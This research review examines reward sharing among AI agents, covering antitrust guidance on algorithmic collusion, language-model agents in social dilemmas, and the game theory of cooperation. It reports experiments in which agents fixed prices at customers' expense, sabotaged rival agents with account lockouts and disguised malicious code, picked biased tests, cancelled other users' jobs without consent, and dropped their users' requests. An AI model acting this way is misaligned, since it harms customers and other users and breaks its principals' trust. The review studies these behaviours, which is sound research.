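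### When sharing harms the public

The gains and losses discussed so far are those of the agents' principals, but the principals' customers can lose when rivals share reward. In the pricing example, two firms that moved from selfish managers to a common reward would raise their prices from 0.67 to 1.00. Their combined profit would rise by 0.11, while consumer surplus, the standard measure of what buyers gain from a purchase, would fall by 0.39. Even at the weights that owners choose for themselves, customers lose about twice as much as the firms gain. Willis and colleagues acknowledge in their conclusion that cooperation can harm those outside the group, and give collusion between firms as an example.

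If each of the two firms contracts to keep three quarters of its profit and give the other a quarter, a manager who maximises what his own firm ends up with gives the rival's profit a third as much weight as his own firm's. This resembles cross-ownership, in which competitors hold shares in each other. A company that owns part of a rival loses less when customers switch to that rival, so it has less reason to cut prices, even if the owners never agree on a price.

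In the two-choice game, sharing would create real gains without harming outsiders, but a developer loses by doing it alone. In price competition, however, a developer can profit without any agreement by building an agent that visibly puts weight on its rival's earnings, and customers pay higher prices as a result.

Fershtman and Judd left such weights out of their own model partly because rewarding a manager for a competitor's profits "could possibly be illegal". The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) has since published guidance on how the law applies to algorithms. The CMA's *AI and collusion* (2026) describes four ways in which algorithms might lead to higher prices:

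1. Rivals agree to collude and use software to carry out the agreement. In a 2016 case, two sellers of posters on Amazon used pricing software to avoid undercutting each other.
2. Rivals use the same algorithm or data service, which passes sensitive information between them or recommends prices based on it.
3. Each company separately uses an algorithm that responds predictably, for example by following a rival's price rises and punishing its cuts.
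4. AI systems that aim only to maximise profit learn to coordinate, although nobody intended it.

The first is plainly illegal in the UK, and the second can be. The main prohibition, in the Competition Act 1998, covers agreements and "concerted practices" between businesses, so it is less clear how it applies to the other two. The CMA adds that it may be able to deal with coordination through a market investigation, which doesn't require proof that the companies had an understanding.

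The guidance doesn't mention reward sharing, but most of the methods for it would raise concerns if competitors used them for pricing. A profit-exchange contract is an agreement between rivals. Reward weighting usually requires each agent to receive the others' earnings during training, and the CMA tells businesses not to share competitively sensitive information with rivals, even indirectly through a consultant or software supplier. Mohamed and colleagues' agents estimate others' rewards from their own experience, so rivals would not need to report their earnings. A company that trained such an agent on its own initiative would be closest to the third case. If it then followed the recommendation from the delegation models and published the agent's weights so that competitors would respond, a regulator might see the publication as an invitation to collude.

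The penalties are large enough to matter to a developer. The CMA can fine a business up to 10% of its annual turnover, and individuals can face fines, disqualification as directors or criminal conviction. Suppliers of pricing advice can also be liable if they help rivals exchange sensitive information, and a developer that sells the same agent to competing firms could be one of those suppliers. According to the law firm Perkins Coie, separate CMA guidance on consumer law makes businesses responsible for what their AI agents do, as they are for their employees. *CMA focus on AI, collusion and competition law*, a briefing by the law firm TLT, describes an investigation that the CMA announced in March 2026 into whether Hilton, IHG and Marriott shared sensitive information through a pricing tool run by the data company CoStar.

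The CMA doesn't regard pricing algorithms as harmful in themselves, and much of the cooperation researchers want from agents has nothing to do with prices. Two delivery companies could agree that their robots will let each other pass on a narrow pavement, and their customers would get parcels sooner. Willis and colleagues' contract would also reduce the companies' incentive to undercut each other, because it covers all of a party's earnings. A contract of the kind Christoffersen and colleagues propose could reward a robot for giving way without affecting the companies' prices.

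## How language-model agents behave when each serves a different user

A company that wants an agent to haggle with suppliers or book appointments usually takes a language model that a developer has already trained and tells it in words what to do. It rarely trains an agent with its own reward. Findings about reward sharing therefore apply to such agents only if these instructions, together with the developer's training, can shape behavior as a reward formula does in the game Cleanup.

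### What takes the place of reward

A learning agent in Cleanup changes its behaviour because apples raise its reward. Developers also use rewards to train language models, but mostly on other tasks and long before the model meets anyone else's agent. A language model's parameters normally stay fixed while it works, so the weight it gives to other parties' interests depends on its training, the system prompt and the user's request. The system prompt contains standing instructions, often from the company that deploys the model. In the request, the user says what they want, but may leave the agent to infer how much it matters.

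Training affects how agents behave even when the task is the same. In *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026), models from different families played a repeated dilemma on a network and cooperated at markedly different levels. Altered versions of related models also behaved differently from one another.

The system prompt is the closest counterpart to a credo. *The AI in the Mirror* (2025) paired models such as GPT-4o in a public goods game and told each one to prioritise collective welfare, its own payoff, or neither. Unlike a credo of ⟨0.2, 0, 0.8⟩, an instruction to prioritise collective welfare does not specify how much an agent should give up for others.

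*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) measured how much instructions to take a collective or selfish attitude change the strategies that language models write. Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini each described strategies for three games in plain language and then turned them into programs. The researchers ran the programs against every possible history of the other players' choices in a short four-player game. The gap between collective and selfish programs was smallest for Gemini in all three games. Two companies using different models could therefore write identical prompts and still deploy agents that differ in how selfishly they act.

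Instructions to be altruistic can also backfire. *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (2025) put altruistic and selfish language-model agents in charge of a shared resource. Smaller models often survived longer when they started out selfish, because the altruists sometimes harvested too little and starved. Under a common reward, starving would lower every agent's reward, so training would push the agents away from it, whereas an instruction does not correct them in this way.

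### Language models in social dilemmas

Current language models defect when they pursue their own payoff in a one-off dilemma. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models in four games, including a Prisoner's Dilemma where cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 2. All six defected throughout. Earlier work had attributed defection to training in step-by-step reasoning, and *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) reported that reasoning models become free-riders in public goods games. *CoopEval* found that newer models defect whether or not reasoning is switched on.

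Other experiments have found the opposite. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) used a game about climate change in which players must contribute to avoid the risk of a collective loss. Most models contributed roughly a fair share at every level of risk, even when there was no risk and contributing achieved nothing. Prompts may explain part of the disagreement, since Tewolde and colleagues gave their agents selfish goals. But reward transfer works by changing incentives, so it may have little effect on a model that contributes regardless of the stakes.

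Tewolde and colleagues' agents did respond to incentives. The researchers added one of four mechanisms to each game:

- **Repetition:** the same players meet again and remember what happened.
- **Reputation:** players change partners but can see a new partner's past behaviour.
- **Mediation:** players can hand their decision to a mediator whose rules everyone knows.
- **Contracts:** players agree on payments that depend on what each of them does.

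Contracts and mediation worked best, while the cooperation that came from repetition fell drastically when partners varied. In the two-choice game, cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 5. Mediation works there because the mediator can cooperate for both players if both delegate, and defect for a player who delegates alone. Delegating is then never worse than defecting, and it earns 4 instead of 0 if the other player also delegates.

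These results, which come from groups of different models, support the case for separate rewards with payments and contracts. Tewolde and colleagues tested every possible match-up. They also simulated a population in which the more successful agents became more common, and this increased cooperation under the mechanisms.

Without such mechanisms, competition favours selfish agents. Willis and colleagues simulated 512 users who could copy the model and attitude of a more successful user. When agents played in larger groups, the population ended up mostly selfish, with poor results for everyone. In their public goods game, which doubles contributions, a player in a group of four gets back half of its own contribution, but a player in a group of 64 gets back only about 3%. Agents could see how many others had cooperated but not who, so they couldn't single out a free-rider. *Will Systems of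 LLM Agents Cooperate* (2025) had used a similar method with small populations and two-player games, where an agent can copy its partner's last move.

Many other tests use GovSim, a 2024 simulation in which agents share a resource such as a fishery and can discuss how much to take. According to *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026), only a small fraction of the models originally tested sustained the resource, mostly because the others failed to reason about the long-term effects of taking too much. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) tested eight newer models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Alibaba and Mistral in a version of the simulation. In one condition, runs with Claude Sonnet 4.5 lasted 10.8 rounds on average and were 62% efficient, while runs with Qwen 3.5 Flash lasted 2.8 rounds and were 19% efficient.

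GovSim experiments don't necessarily mix models from different developers. *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) ran each team on a single model so that differences in ability wouldn't affect the results. This suits the paper's purpose but excludes the situation that concerned Radke and colleagues.

### One agent for everyone, or one each

Players in these games know their payoffs, whereas an agent with a real user has to work out what a request implies. Paliskara and colleagues studied this with simulated users in four environments:

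- **Compute budget:** 4 to 16 researchers have jobs to run overnight, but their shared budget can't cover them all.
- **Merge queue:** four programmers each want a fix added to shared software before a deadline, and there isn't time to test every fix.
- **Clinic:** urgent patients need appointments on a day that is already full, so an agent must move a routine patient and rebook them.
- **Personal assistant:** 4 to 16 people share a food order or a booking, and one of them has made a particular request.

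The researchers compared teams, in which each user had an agent and the agents could exchange messages, with a coordinator, a single agent that served everyone. They tested Claude Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 from Anthropic, GPT-5.6-sol and GPT-5.6-terra from OpenAI, and Qwen3.8-max from Alibaba. Most comparisons used at least 20 runs for each of the 77 scenarios. Only the Claude models took part in all four environments, and the table shows their results:

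| Environment (what the percentage measures) | Opus 5, coordinator | Opus 5, team | Sonnet 5, coordinator | Sonnet 5, team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute budget (share of best possible value) | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Merge queue (share of best possible value) | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic (urgent patient booked, moved patient rebooked) | 84% | 71% | 74% | 65% |
| Personal assistant (request honoured) | 88% | 44% | 75% | 37% |

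The other models mostly showed the same pattern, although GPT-5.6-terra's team nearly matched its coordinator in the clinic when each patient gave all the facts in one call. The researchers are releasing every environment except the merge queue as MAMUBench, a benchmark with 74 scenarios.

#### Compute budget and merge queue

In one compute scenario, four users want 288 million tokens of work from a budget of 100 million. Nadia needs 72 million for evidence that executives will review on Monday. Viktor wants ten runs for a paper, at 5.4 million each, but says the later ones add less. Omar's 72 million are for routine checks, and Rosa's 90 million can wait until Friday. Nadia's work and five of Viktor's runs would fit within the budget. Omar and Rosa have told their agents they can give way, so the agents could agree to this plan without betraying any user.

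Teams often failed to make such a plan because many agents did nothing. In Sonnet 5 teams of four, 66% of the agents acted at some point, but in teams of sixteen only 10% did. With GPT-5.6-sol, the share was 82% in teams of four and 25% in teams of sixteen. Larger teams also scored lower partly because they used tokens on jobs that never finished.

Agents from OpenAI and Alibaba stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run. Sonnet 5 did so 0.59 times per run, and Opus 5 never did. But runs with such interference usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without it. This apparent aggression may therefore have helped the group, though that may not satisfy a user whose job was cancelled.

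Adding a team leader with no jobs of its own raised the Claude teams' scores by 13 to 57 percentage points. Teams of four and eight even beat the coordinator when their leader was told to rank jobs strictly by value. That comparison favors the leader, because the coordinator was told only to do its best for everyone.

In the merge queue, teams put only 19% to 49% of pairs of fixes in order of value, while a random order would get about half right. The coordinator got at least 97% right. A leader helped here too but wasn't necessary. Opus 5 teams recovered nearly all of the lost value once every agent knew the release manager's priorities, and Sonnet 5 teams did so if the researchers also told them to drop the last fix.

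#### Clinic

Some clinic scenarios spread the relevant facts across several calls. In one, a man who takes warfarin, a blood thinner, calls to postpone next week's blood test. His daughter, calling another agent about her inhaler, mentions that a dentist has just put him on an antibiotic. According to his chart, he should be tested on the day he starts any medicine that interacts with warfarin, so he needs an appointment today, but neither call reveals this by itself.

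Agents often failed to book urgent patients even when they had the facts. For 80% of the patients that Opus 5 teams missed in these scattered scenarios, at least one agent had every relevant fact by the end. Opus 5 often booked patients for a later day instead of moving a routine appointment. Sonnet 5 more often offered an alternative, such as the waiting list or self-care advice.

Talking to one another didn't help the agents much either. Opus 5 teams succeeded 81% of the time when they couldn't exchange messages and 70% when they could. Agents that couldn't exchange messages could still read one another's notes on the patients' records.

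Clearer instructions solved most of the problem. The researchers told every agent not to substitute anything for a same-day appointment, to act on information about a patient even if it came from another caller, and to book before ending the call. Success rose to 95% for Opus 5 and 92% for Sonnet 5, higher than their coordinators' rates, though the coordinators didn't receive these instructions. The original gap may also be somewhat exaggerated for Sonnet 5, because the researchers chose scenarios that a Sonnet 5 coordinator could handle well.

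#### Personal assistant

Users in the shared orders sometimes ask for less than their share. Darius, who has coeliac disease, wants two cheap gluten-free side dishes so that his colleagues can spend more of a $92 budget. Following his wishes brings the group's total to $91.90, which leaves only 10 cents.

An agent often placed the order before it had read the request. Across four models, the request had been sent to the ordering agent by the time it placed the order in at least 94% of completed runs, but had entered that agent's context in only 47% to 67%. Agents followed the request in 56% to 68% of runs when it had arrived in time and in 19% to 36% when it had not. In 65% to 77% of runs, at least one agent made a change that violated the request. Claude agents also made unsupported claims about people in more than half of their runs, as judged by Claude Opus 5, one of the two models tested.

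The best remedies changed the ordering system. Failed Opus 5 runs succeeded 45.5% of the time when rerun without changes. Blocking checkout until the agent had read its messages raised the success rate to 73.1% for Opus 5, and from 30.3% to 62.3% for Sonnet 5. Letting only a leader place the order made almost no difference. House rules against changing other people's items helped, but teams still fell well short of the coordinator. Agents made over 90% of their harmful changes to others' items before hearing from the agent concerned.

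### Conflict of interest or poor coordination

A coordinator serves everyone, but it also sees all the requests and makes every decision, so its advantage over a team doesn't show how much the team loses from its members having different goals.

The clinic gives the clearest indication. Patients need the same appointments whether the facts arrive in one call or several, so scattering the facts makes coordination harder without changing anyone's interests. The table shows how far teams fell behind their coordinators:

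| Model | Facts in one call | Facts scattered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 12.2 points | 14.4 points |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.5 points | 14.8 points |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 4.0 points | 35.7 points |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 0.3 points | 25.3 points |
| Qwen3.8-max | 9.6 points | 8.4 points |

For Sonnet 5 and both OpenAI models, most of the gap appeared only when agents had to piece the facts together. Opus 5 and Qwen3.8-max had a sizeable gap even when their agents didn't have to do this. Selfishness probably doesn't explain Opus 5's gap, since its agents tended to spare the routine patients at the expense of their own callers. Training them to care more about others might make this worse.

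The merge queue also suggests poor coordination. In one scenario, the agents' working notes already included an instruction to merge the most valuable set of fixes and delay the least important one. The agents roughly shared a goal but had no shared ranking of the fixes, and giving them one removed most of the loss.

Agents can fail to cooperate even when their interests don't conflict. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) told agents to maximise the group's revenue in a setting where they lost nothing by helping each other. OpenAI's o3 reached only 17% of the best possible result, while the weaker o3-mini reached 50%. To separate unwillingness from inability, the researchers automated one side of the agents' communication and found that several capable models withheld information even though they gained nothing by it.

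Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) includes a test in which groups of four Claude agents had to choose the better of two options. Each agent had a common set of facts that favoured the wrong option, plus facts of its own that pointed to the right one. Groups running on Claude Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, compared with 17% to 36% for groups running on other Claude models. A single agent with all the facts was nearly always right.

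Poor coordination therefore probably explains most of the loss in Paliskara and colleagues' experiments. The experiments don't show that conflicts of interest are harmless, because the researchers chose requests that left room for compromise. But they suggest that developers could agree to share reward fully and still get poor results if their agents act before reading their messages.

### Rival sellers and incompatible instructions

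In one of Anthropic's tests of sharper conflicts, three to eight Claude agents sold goods bought at the same wholesale price, each trying to maximise its own profit. In the textbook version of this game, sellers of identical goods undercut one another until the price falls to cost. When the agents had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without a private channel, they used a public list to match one another's prices to the penny.

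Language-model agents serving different users cooperated at their customers' expense, even though they shared no reward. Anthropic doesn't report how far prices rose, so the size of the harm is unknown. Anthropic suggests that the agents' similarity is part of the cause, since copies of one model tend to make the same choices. Similarity doesn't always favour cooperation, though. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, Claude agents that could talk to one another settled on the same strategy and all defected at the same moment. In another experiment, agents competing for limited computing capacity flooded the system with requests, and in one run it accepted only 117 of 2.4 million.

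Another experiment gave agents goals that they couldn't all achieve. Three copies of the same Claude model each had to rewrite the same program, but in different languages, and none knew at first that the others existed. Anthropic ran this 120 times per model and watched the agents for four hours each time. Agents of every model tested soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They disabled one another's accounts, ran scripts that repeatedly shut down rival programs, and disguised malicious code as another agent's work.

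These conflicts ended very differently depending on the model. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce, while most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or were never settled. Agents running on Anthropic's Mythos models often locked the others out before agreeing to a truce, so greater ability didn't simply make agents gentler.

In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents held a contest to see which programming language performed best, and the losers conceded. The agent working in Rust had looked for tests that seemed neutral but were likely to favour Rust. By conceding, its rivals ended the fighting but abandoned what their own users had asked for. Those users might reasonably have wanted their agents to stop and ask first, as agents did in many of the other truces.

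All three agents in each run had identical training, so the conflict came entirely from their instructions. Using one developer's model for everyone would not have prevented it. Concern for the other users would not have been enough by itself either, because the agents had to discover that those users existed and then agree on one language.

### Agents from different developers

Paliskara and colleagues ran all the agents in each team on the same model, and Anthropic tested only its own models. Both studies therefore show what happens when agents serve different principals, but not when they come from different developers. Tewolde and colleagues' match-ups come closer to showing the effect of different developers, but their agents play small games and have no user whose request they must interpret.

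Models may favor others from their own family. *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo, 2026) tested one model from each of five developers (Kimi K3, Grok 4.3, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8) in seven settings. It measured whether a model acted as if another model's welfare mattered, for example by supporting an agent that expressed distress. Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro showed more regard for models from their own family than for others.

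This resembles the "parochial" type that economists expect to spread when agents can choose their partners. But comforting another agent is very different from giving it some of a principal's money, and Opus 4.8 helped more when it had to give up less to do so. Cassel and colleagues also warn that such regard could make misaligned agents more likely to cooperate with one another.

Products already bring different developers' agents together. Paliskara and colleagues mention Slack channels in which a team can work with Claude, Devin and GitHub Copilot, and a DoorDash tool that lets several people's agents add to one food order. However, evidence about how such agents treat one another comes mostly from simulations. Anthropic says behaviour in a real deployment inspired its experiment with incompatible instructions, but it doesn't report how often such conflicts occur.

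The simulations leave out much of what might make real agents behave better or worse. Nadia, Viktor and the other users follow scripts, so they can't complain halfway through or switch to another provider. A run covers one night, one morning or one dinner, which gives agents little chance to build a reputation or punish a partner later. Small changes to the instructions moved the clinic results by more than 20 points, so a company with better prompts could get quite different results from the same model. The experiments are expensive to repeat, since running each MAMUBench scenario once with a team of Opus 5 agents processes about 3.4 billion tokens.

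Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have released stronger models since these experiments. Those models may coordinate better, as Mythos 5 did in Anthropic's tests, but o3 did worse than o3-mini, which is a reason to test them rather than assume they will.

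## How far cooperation can be predicted from the way reward is shared

Testing every combination of agents is expensive, so a developer would prefer to calculate in advance whether a given way of sharing reward will make the agents cooperate. The usual method is to work out which choice earns an agent more reward. But in some experiments, learning agents have made the choice that earned them less, whether that was cooperating or defecting.

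### The calculation for a single round

Radke and colleagues made this calculation for agents with credos, the weights an agent puts on its own reward (ψ), its team's (φ) and the whole system's (ω). In their version of the two-choice game, an agent meets a teammate with probability *v* and otherwise meets an outsider. The calculation assumes the agent must choose without knowing which it has met. Cooperating lowers the agent's own reward by *c* and raises its partner's by *b* whatever the partner does, so the partner's choice does not affect the comparison between cooperating and not cooperating.

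The table shows how each part of the agent's reward changes if it cooperates instead of defecting. A shared reward is the average of the two players' rewards, as in the paper.

| Part of the credo | Partner is a teammate | Partner is an outsider |
|---|---|---|
| Self (ψ) | −*c* | −*c* |
| Team (φ) | (*b* − *c*)/2 | −*c* |
| System (ω) | (*b* − *c*)/2 | (*b* − *c*)/2 |

On average, the team part changes by *v*(*b* − *c*)/2 − (1 − *v*)*c*, which simplifies to *v*(*b* + *c*)/2 − *c*. Cooperating is therefore at least as good as defecting if

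$$\phi\left(\frac{v(b+c)}{2} - c\right) + \omega\,\frac{b-c}{2} \;\geq\; \psi c$$

The inequality that Radke and colleagues print is slightly different:

$$\phi\left(v - \frac{2c}{b+c}\right) + \omega\,\frac{b-c}{2} \;\geq\; \psi c$$

This appears to be an algebra mistake. The appendix reaches the correct team term, then doubles it and divides it by *b* + *c* without doing the same to the other terms. The rescaled term comes from an earlier paper, *Exploring the Benefits of Teams in Multiagent Learning* (Radke, Larson and Brecht, 2022), which showed that agents that care only about their team should cooperate if *v* is at least 2*c*/(*b* + *c*). Rescaling was harmless there because the inequality had no other terms.

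The mistake can reverse a prediction. Suppose *b* = 5, *c* = 1 and *v* = 0.5, and an agent puts 0.2 of its weight on itself and 0.8 on its team:

| | Derived from the payoffs | As printed |
|---|---|---|
| Team term | 0.50 | 0.17 |
| Team term × 0.8 | 0.40 | 0.13 |
| Cost to the agent itself, 0.2 × 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Prediction | Cooperate | Defect |

In this environment, under the corrected formula, an agent that divides its weight between itself and its team can put up to a third on itself before defecting becomes the better choice. The printed formula sets that limit at a seventh. The correction changes 13 of the predictions for the experiment's 189 combinations of credo and environment. In 12 of them, the printed formula favours cooperation and the corrected one favours defection.

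### Agents that cooperated against their incentives

To compare these predictions with behaviour, Radke and colleagues trained 25 agents in five teams of five. They kept *b* at 5 and combined three costs with three chances of meeting a teammate, which gave nine environments. They tried 21 credos in each, with five random seeds and a million episodes per run. For agents that care only about their team, the printed and corrected formulas agree:

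| Cost of cooperating | Chance of a teammate needed | Tested chances that are high enough |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.57 | none |
| 3 | 0.75 | none |

The tested chances were 0.06, 0.2 and 0.5, so these agents had an incentive to defect in eight of the nine environments. They learned to cooperate in five, which means the prediction failed in at least four. The extreme cases were easier to predict. In the environment that the paper plots in detail, purely self-interested agents soon defected against everyone, and agents on a common reward learned to cooperate with everyone.

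The failure is worse than this count suggests, because the agents could see which team their partner belonged to. An agent that cares only about its team should cooperate with teammates and defect against outsiders in all nine environments, since helping an outsider only lowers the team's reward. But when the cost was 1 and the chance of meeting a teammate was 0.2, almost every agent learned to cooperate with outsiders too.

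Retaliation can't explain this. The agents never saw what their partner did or which individual it was, and they had no memory of earlier rounds, so they couldn't punish an outsider for defecting.

The formula also treats shared rewards as an average over two players, whereas the training reward averages over five teammates or all 25 agents. An agent with a credo of ⟨0.2, 0, 0.8⟩ gives its own reward a weight of 0.2 + 0.8/25, or 0.232, and each other agent's a weight of 0.032. If *c* = 1, it loses 0.232 by cooperating and gains 5 × 0.032, or 0.16, so it should defect, although the formula predicts cooperation by a wide margin. With ⟨0.2, 0.8, 0⟩, an agent loses 0.36 by helping a teammate and gains 0.8. This would explain why agents with a self-weight of 0.2 cooperated more when the rest of their weight was on the team than when it was on the system.

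Wider averaging also weakens the incentive to defect against outsiders. When an agent gives up 1 unit of reward to help an outsider, its team's average falls by only 0.2, a small change to detect among the results of four teammates' games. If the agent treated everyone alike, cooperating would be at least as good as defecting whenever *v* ≥ *c*/*b*. This condition holds in three of the nine environments, with equality in one, so it leaves at least two cases of cooperation unexplained.

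Radke and colleagues hypothesize that cooperating with teammates gives agents strong positive feedback, and that sharing reward reduces the noise in what they learn about particular actions. They suggest that the agents may then carry the habit of cooperating over to outsiders. The paper does not test this hypothesis, but two experiments bear on it.

Radke and colleagues (2022) trained 30 agents in five teams of six. The agents always cooperated with teammates, but they defected against outsiders when the benefit of cooperation, *b*, was 2 and cooperated when it was 5. An outsider keeps the whole benefit, so the size of the benefit shouldn't affect how a team treats outsiders. But a larger benefit makes cooperating with teammates more rewarding, which fits the idea that the habit of cooperating with teammates spreads to outsiders.

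In the later study of team size, Radke and colleagues gave agents a single teammate, whom they met only 3% of the time. With *b* = 5 and *c* = 1, even an agent that treated everyone alike would need to meet its teammate 20% of the time before cooperating brought it more reward than defecting. The agents cooperated at a high rate anyway, while agents with no teammates learned to defect. As teams grew, agents saw less difference in value between cooperating and defecting, and in a team of 30 they played almost at random. Incentives would not predict random play either, because one choice always brings more reward than the other.

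Neither experiment isolates the proposed cause. A more direct test would give each agent a separate record of what it had learned about each team, so that lessons about teammates couldn't affect how it treated outsiders. If the agents still cooperated with outsiders, the hypothesis would be wrong.

Agents can also cooperate against their incentives even when they aren't on a team. *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* (2022) simulated two Q-learners, simple agents that keep a running estimate of what each action earns. They had no memory of past play, and defecting was always the better choice. When mutual cooperation was attractive enough, they still cooperated in irregular cycles. Both agents defected once their estimate for cooperating fell below their estimate for defecting. The estimate for defecting then dropped almost immediately, and they went back to cooperating.

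### Measuring incentives with a Schelling diagram

Cleanup and Harvest have no payoff table that shows an agent's incentives. *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of reputation and cooperation in human groups* (2021) points out that in worlds where agents move around and their actions have delayed effects, it is hard to write rules that guarantee a social dilemma, so researchers measure the payoffs instead.

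Researchers choose one policy to represent cooperation and another to represent defection, then run the game with every possible mix of cooperators and defectors. They plot the results in a Schelling diagram, named after Thomas Schelling. One curve shows what a player earns by cooperating, and another shows what it earns by defecting. The horizontal axis gives the number of other players who cooperate.

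*Statistical discrimination in learning agents* (2021) describes a six-player game in which cooperators paddle and defectors flail. If three of the other five players paddle, the sixth player earns about 800 by paddling and 490 by flailing, so it should paddle. In a strict social dilemma, a player would earn more by defecting, however many of the others cooperated.

In many dilemmas, the defectors' curve is higher than the cooperators' only when certain numbers of the other players cooperate. Du and colleagues count a game as a dilemma only if it has at least one of two properties: greed, where a player gains by defecting when all the others cooperate, and fear, where a player gains by defecting when all the others defect. *OpenSocialJax* (2026) tested for both in its own version of Cleanup by telling a language model, GPT-6-Luna, to play as a cooperator or a defector. It found greed. It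 did not find fear, because apples grow only if someone cleans, so a lone cleaner earned more than an agent in a group where nobody cleaned.

Other versions of Cleanup give a lone cleaner less reason to work. Willis and colleagues used a version in 2025 in which at least two agents must clean at once to reduce the pollution. In the version by Guo and colleagues, apples need at least three cleaners to grow. A correct forecast for one version could therefore easily be wrong for another.

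### A dilemma that turned out not to be one

Willis and colleagues used Schelling diagrams to check three worlds. Commons Harvest and Clean Up met their definition of a social dilemma, but Externality Mushrooms, which looks like one from its rules, did not. Five agents in this world gather mushrooms of four colours:

| Mushroom | Effect when an agent eats it |
|---|---|
| Red | The eater gets 1 |
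| Green | All five agents share 2, so each gets 0.4 |
| Blue | The other four agents share 3, so each gets 0.75 |
| Orange | Red mushrooms are destroyed |

A selfish agent seems to do best by eating red mushrooms, while the group gains more from green and blue ones. The group's total reward fell slightly as agents shared more, even though reward exchange ought to help here.

In the Schelling diagram, the total reward was highest when one player defected, whereas the definition requires every additional cooperator to raise it. Agents also generally received more reward themselves by following the cooperative policy, because eating a mushroom makes more of the same colour grow. An agent that eats a green mushroom instead of a red one gives up 0.6 but gets 0.4 for each extra green mushroom that the others later eat, so two extra mushrooms are enough to make up for the loss.

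The learners often missed this advantage. When Willis and colleagues trained five self-interested agents together from scratch, the agents ate almost nothing but red mushrooms and earned little, although each could have earned more by switching to green ones. Agents that started alone and gained companions one at a time learned to eat green mushrooms. For a lone agent, a green mushroom is worth 2 and a red one is worth 1, so it easily learns to eat green ones and can keep doing so as others arrive.

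The agents trained together here failed to cooperate although cooperating paid more, whereas those in the credo experiment learned to cooperate although defecting paid more. Someone who looked only at the immediate payoffs would have predicted the behaviour of the agents here correctly, but for the wrong reason, and would have expected reward exchange to improve it.

A Schelling diagram also depends on which policies the researchers choose. In the Clean Up diagram, both cooperators and defectors clean the river, but cooperators usually start when there is less pollution. The diagram shows that this difference creates a dilemma, but reveals little about an agent that never cleans. Incentives can also change during training. Perolat and colleagues drew diagrams for successive stages of learning in their early version of Harvest, where agents could remove one another by tagging. At one stage,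 every agent lost if another stopped tagging, while at a different stage the remaining taggers gained and only the non-taggers lost.

### Cooperation above the threshold

The self-interest level does not exactly predict whether agents will cooperate. It is the largest share of their reward that agents can keep while cooperation remains their best choice, so agents that keep less should cooperate and agents that keep more should defect. But some of the agents that Willis and colleagues trained learned to cooperate while keeping slightly more than the estimated level. Unlike the agents used to make the estimate, they did not start with selfish group habits.

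The level is therefore better understood as a safety margin than as a line between cooperation and defection. Agents below it should end up cooperating from almost any starting point, but a group above it may settle on either cooperation or defection, so Willis and colleagues recommend staying at the level. A developer who sees agents sharing less than the level requires can't conclude that they will defect.

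### Why repetition allows many outcomes

Even perfectly rational agents can be hard to predict if they meet repeatedly. Suppose that in the two-choice game, with *b* = 5 and *c* = 1, agent B always cooperates while agent A defects in three rounds out of four. A earns 4.75 per round on average and B earns 0.25. If either departs from this pattern, both defect forever and earn nothing. When the agents care enough about the future, neither gains by departing, so this unequal pattern is an equilibrium. Mutual cooperation, which earns each agent 4 per round, is another, and so is constant mutual defection.

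The folk theorem generalises this example. Game theorists gave it that name because it was common knowledge among them in the 1950s, before anyone had published it. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, sets out a later version by Fudenberg and Maskin:

1. Work out the least that the others can hold each player to if they try to hurt it. In the two-choice game this is 0, because a player can always defect.
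2. Take all the average payoffs that the players could reach by mixing the game's outcomes over time.
3. Keep those in which every player gets more than its minimum.
4. If the players are patient enough and can see one another's past actions, each remaining combination is the result of some equilibrium.

The theorem also requires that players' payoffs can vary independently, and players may need a shared source of random numbers to reach a given combination of payoffs exactly. In the two-choice game, the theorem permits results in which both agents get almost nothing, both get 4, or one gets nearly 4.8 and the other almost nothing, so knowing that two agents reached an equilibrium tells us very little about their payoffs.

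Partial reward sharing doesn't necessarily remove this problem. If each agent keeps 80% of its reward and gives the other 20%, cooperating is the better choice in any single round. But a defector can still limit its partner to 0.2 per round, so the theorem permits any achievable combination of rewards in which each agent gets more than 0.2 per round. In principle, patient agents could be stuck defecting half the time because each would punish the other for cooperating out of turn. Learning agents probably wouldn't find this strange arrangement, but the way they share reward doesn't by itself rule it out.

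Tewolde and colleagues prove a narrower result that is closer to what a developer wants. If some outcome is better for every player than an equilibrium of the original game, sufficiently patient players can sustain it by playing the game repeatedly. Each player labels everyone, itself included, as good or bad, and a player becomes bad if it fails to do its part while everyone is still good. The result does not show that players will find the cooperative outcome.

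What agents can sustain also depends on how they punish defection. Garrido-Merchán uses a prisoner's dilemma in which both players get 3 for cooperating and 1 for defecting, while a lone defector gets 5 and its victim 0. The discount factor, between 0 and 1, sets how much an agent values later rewards. At 0.6, an agent's total reward depends on how its partner responds to defection:

| What the agent does | Partner defects forever after one defection | Partner copies the agent's last move |
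|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| Always defect | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| Alternate, defecting first | under 6.5 | 7.8 |

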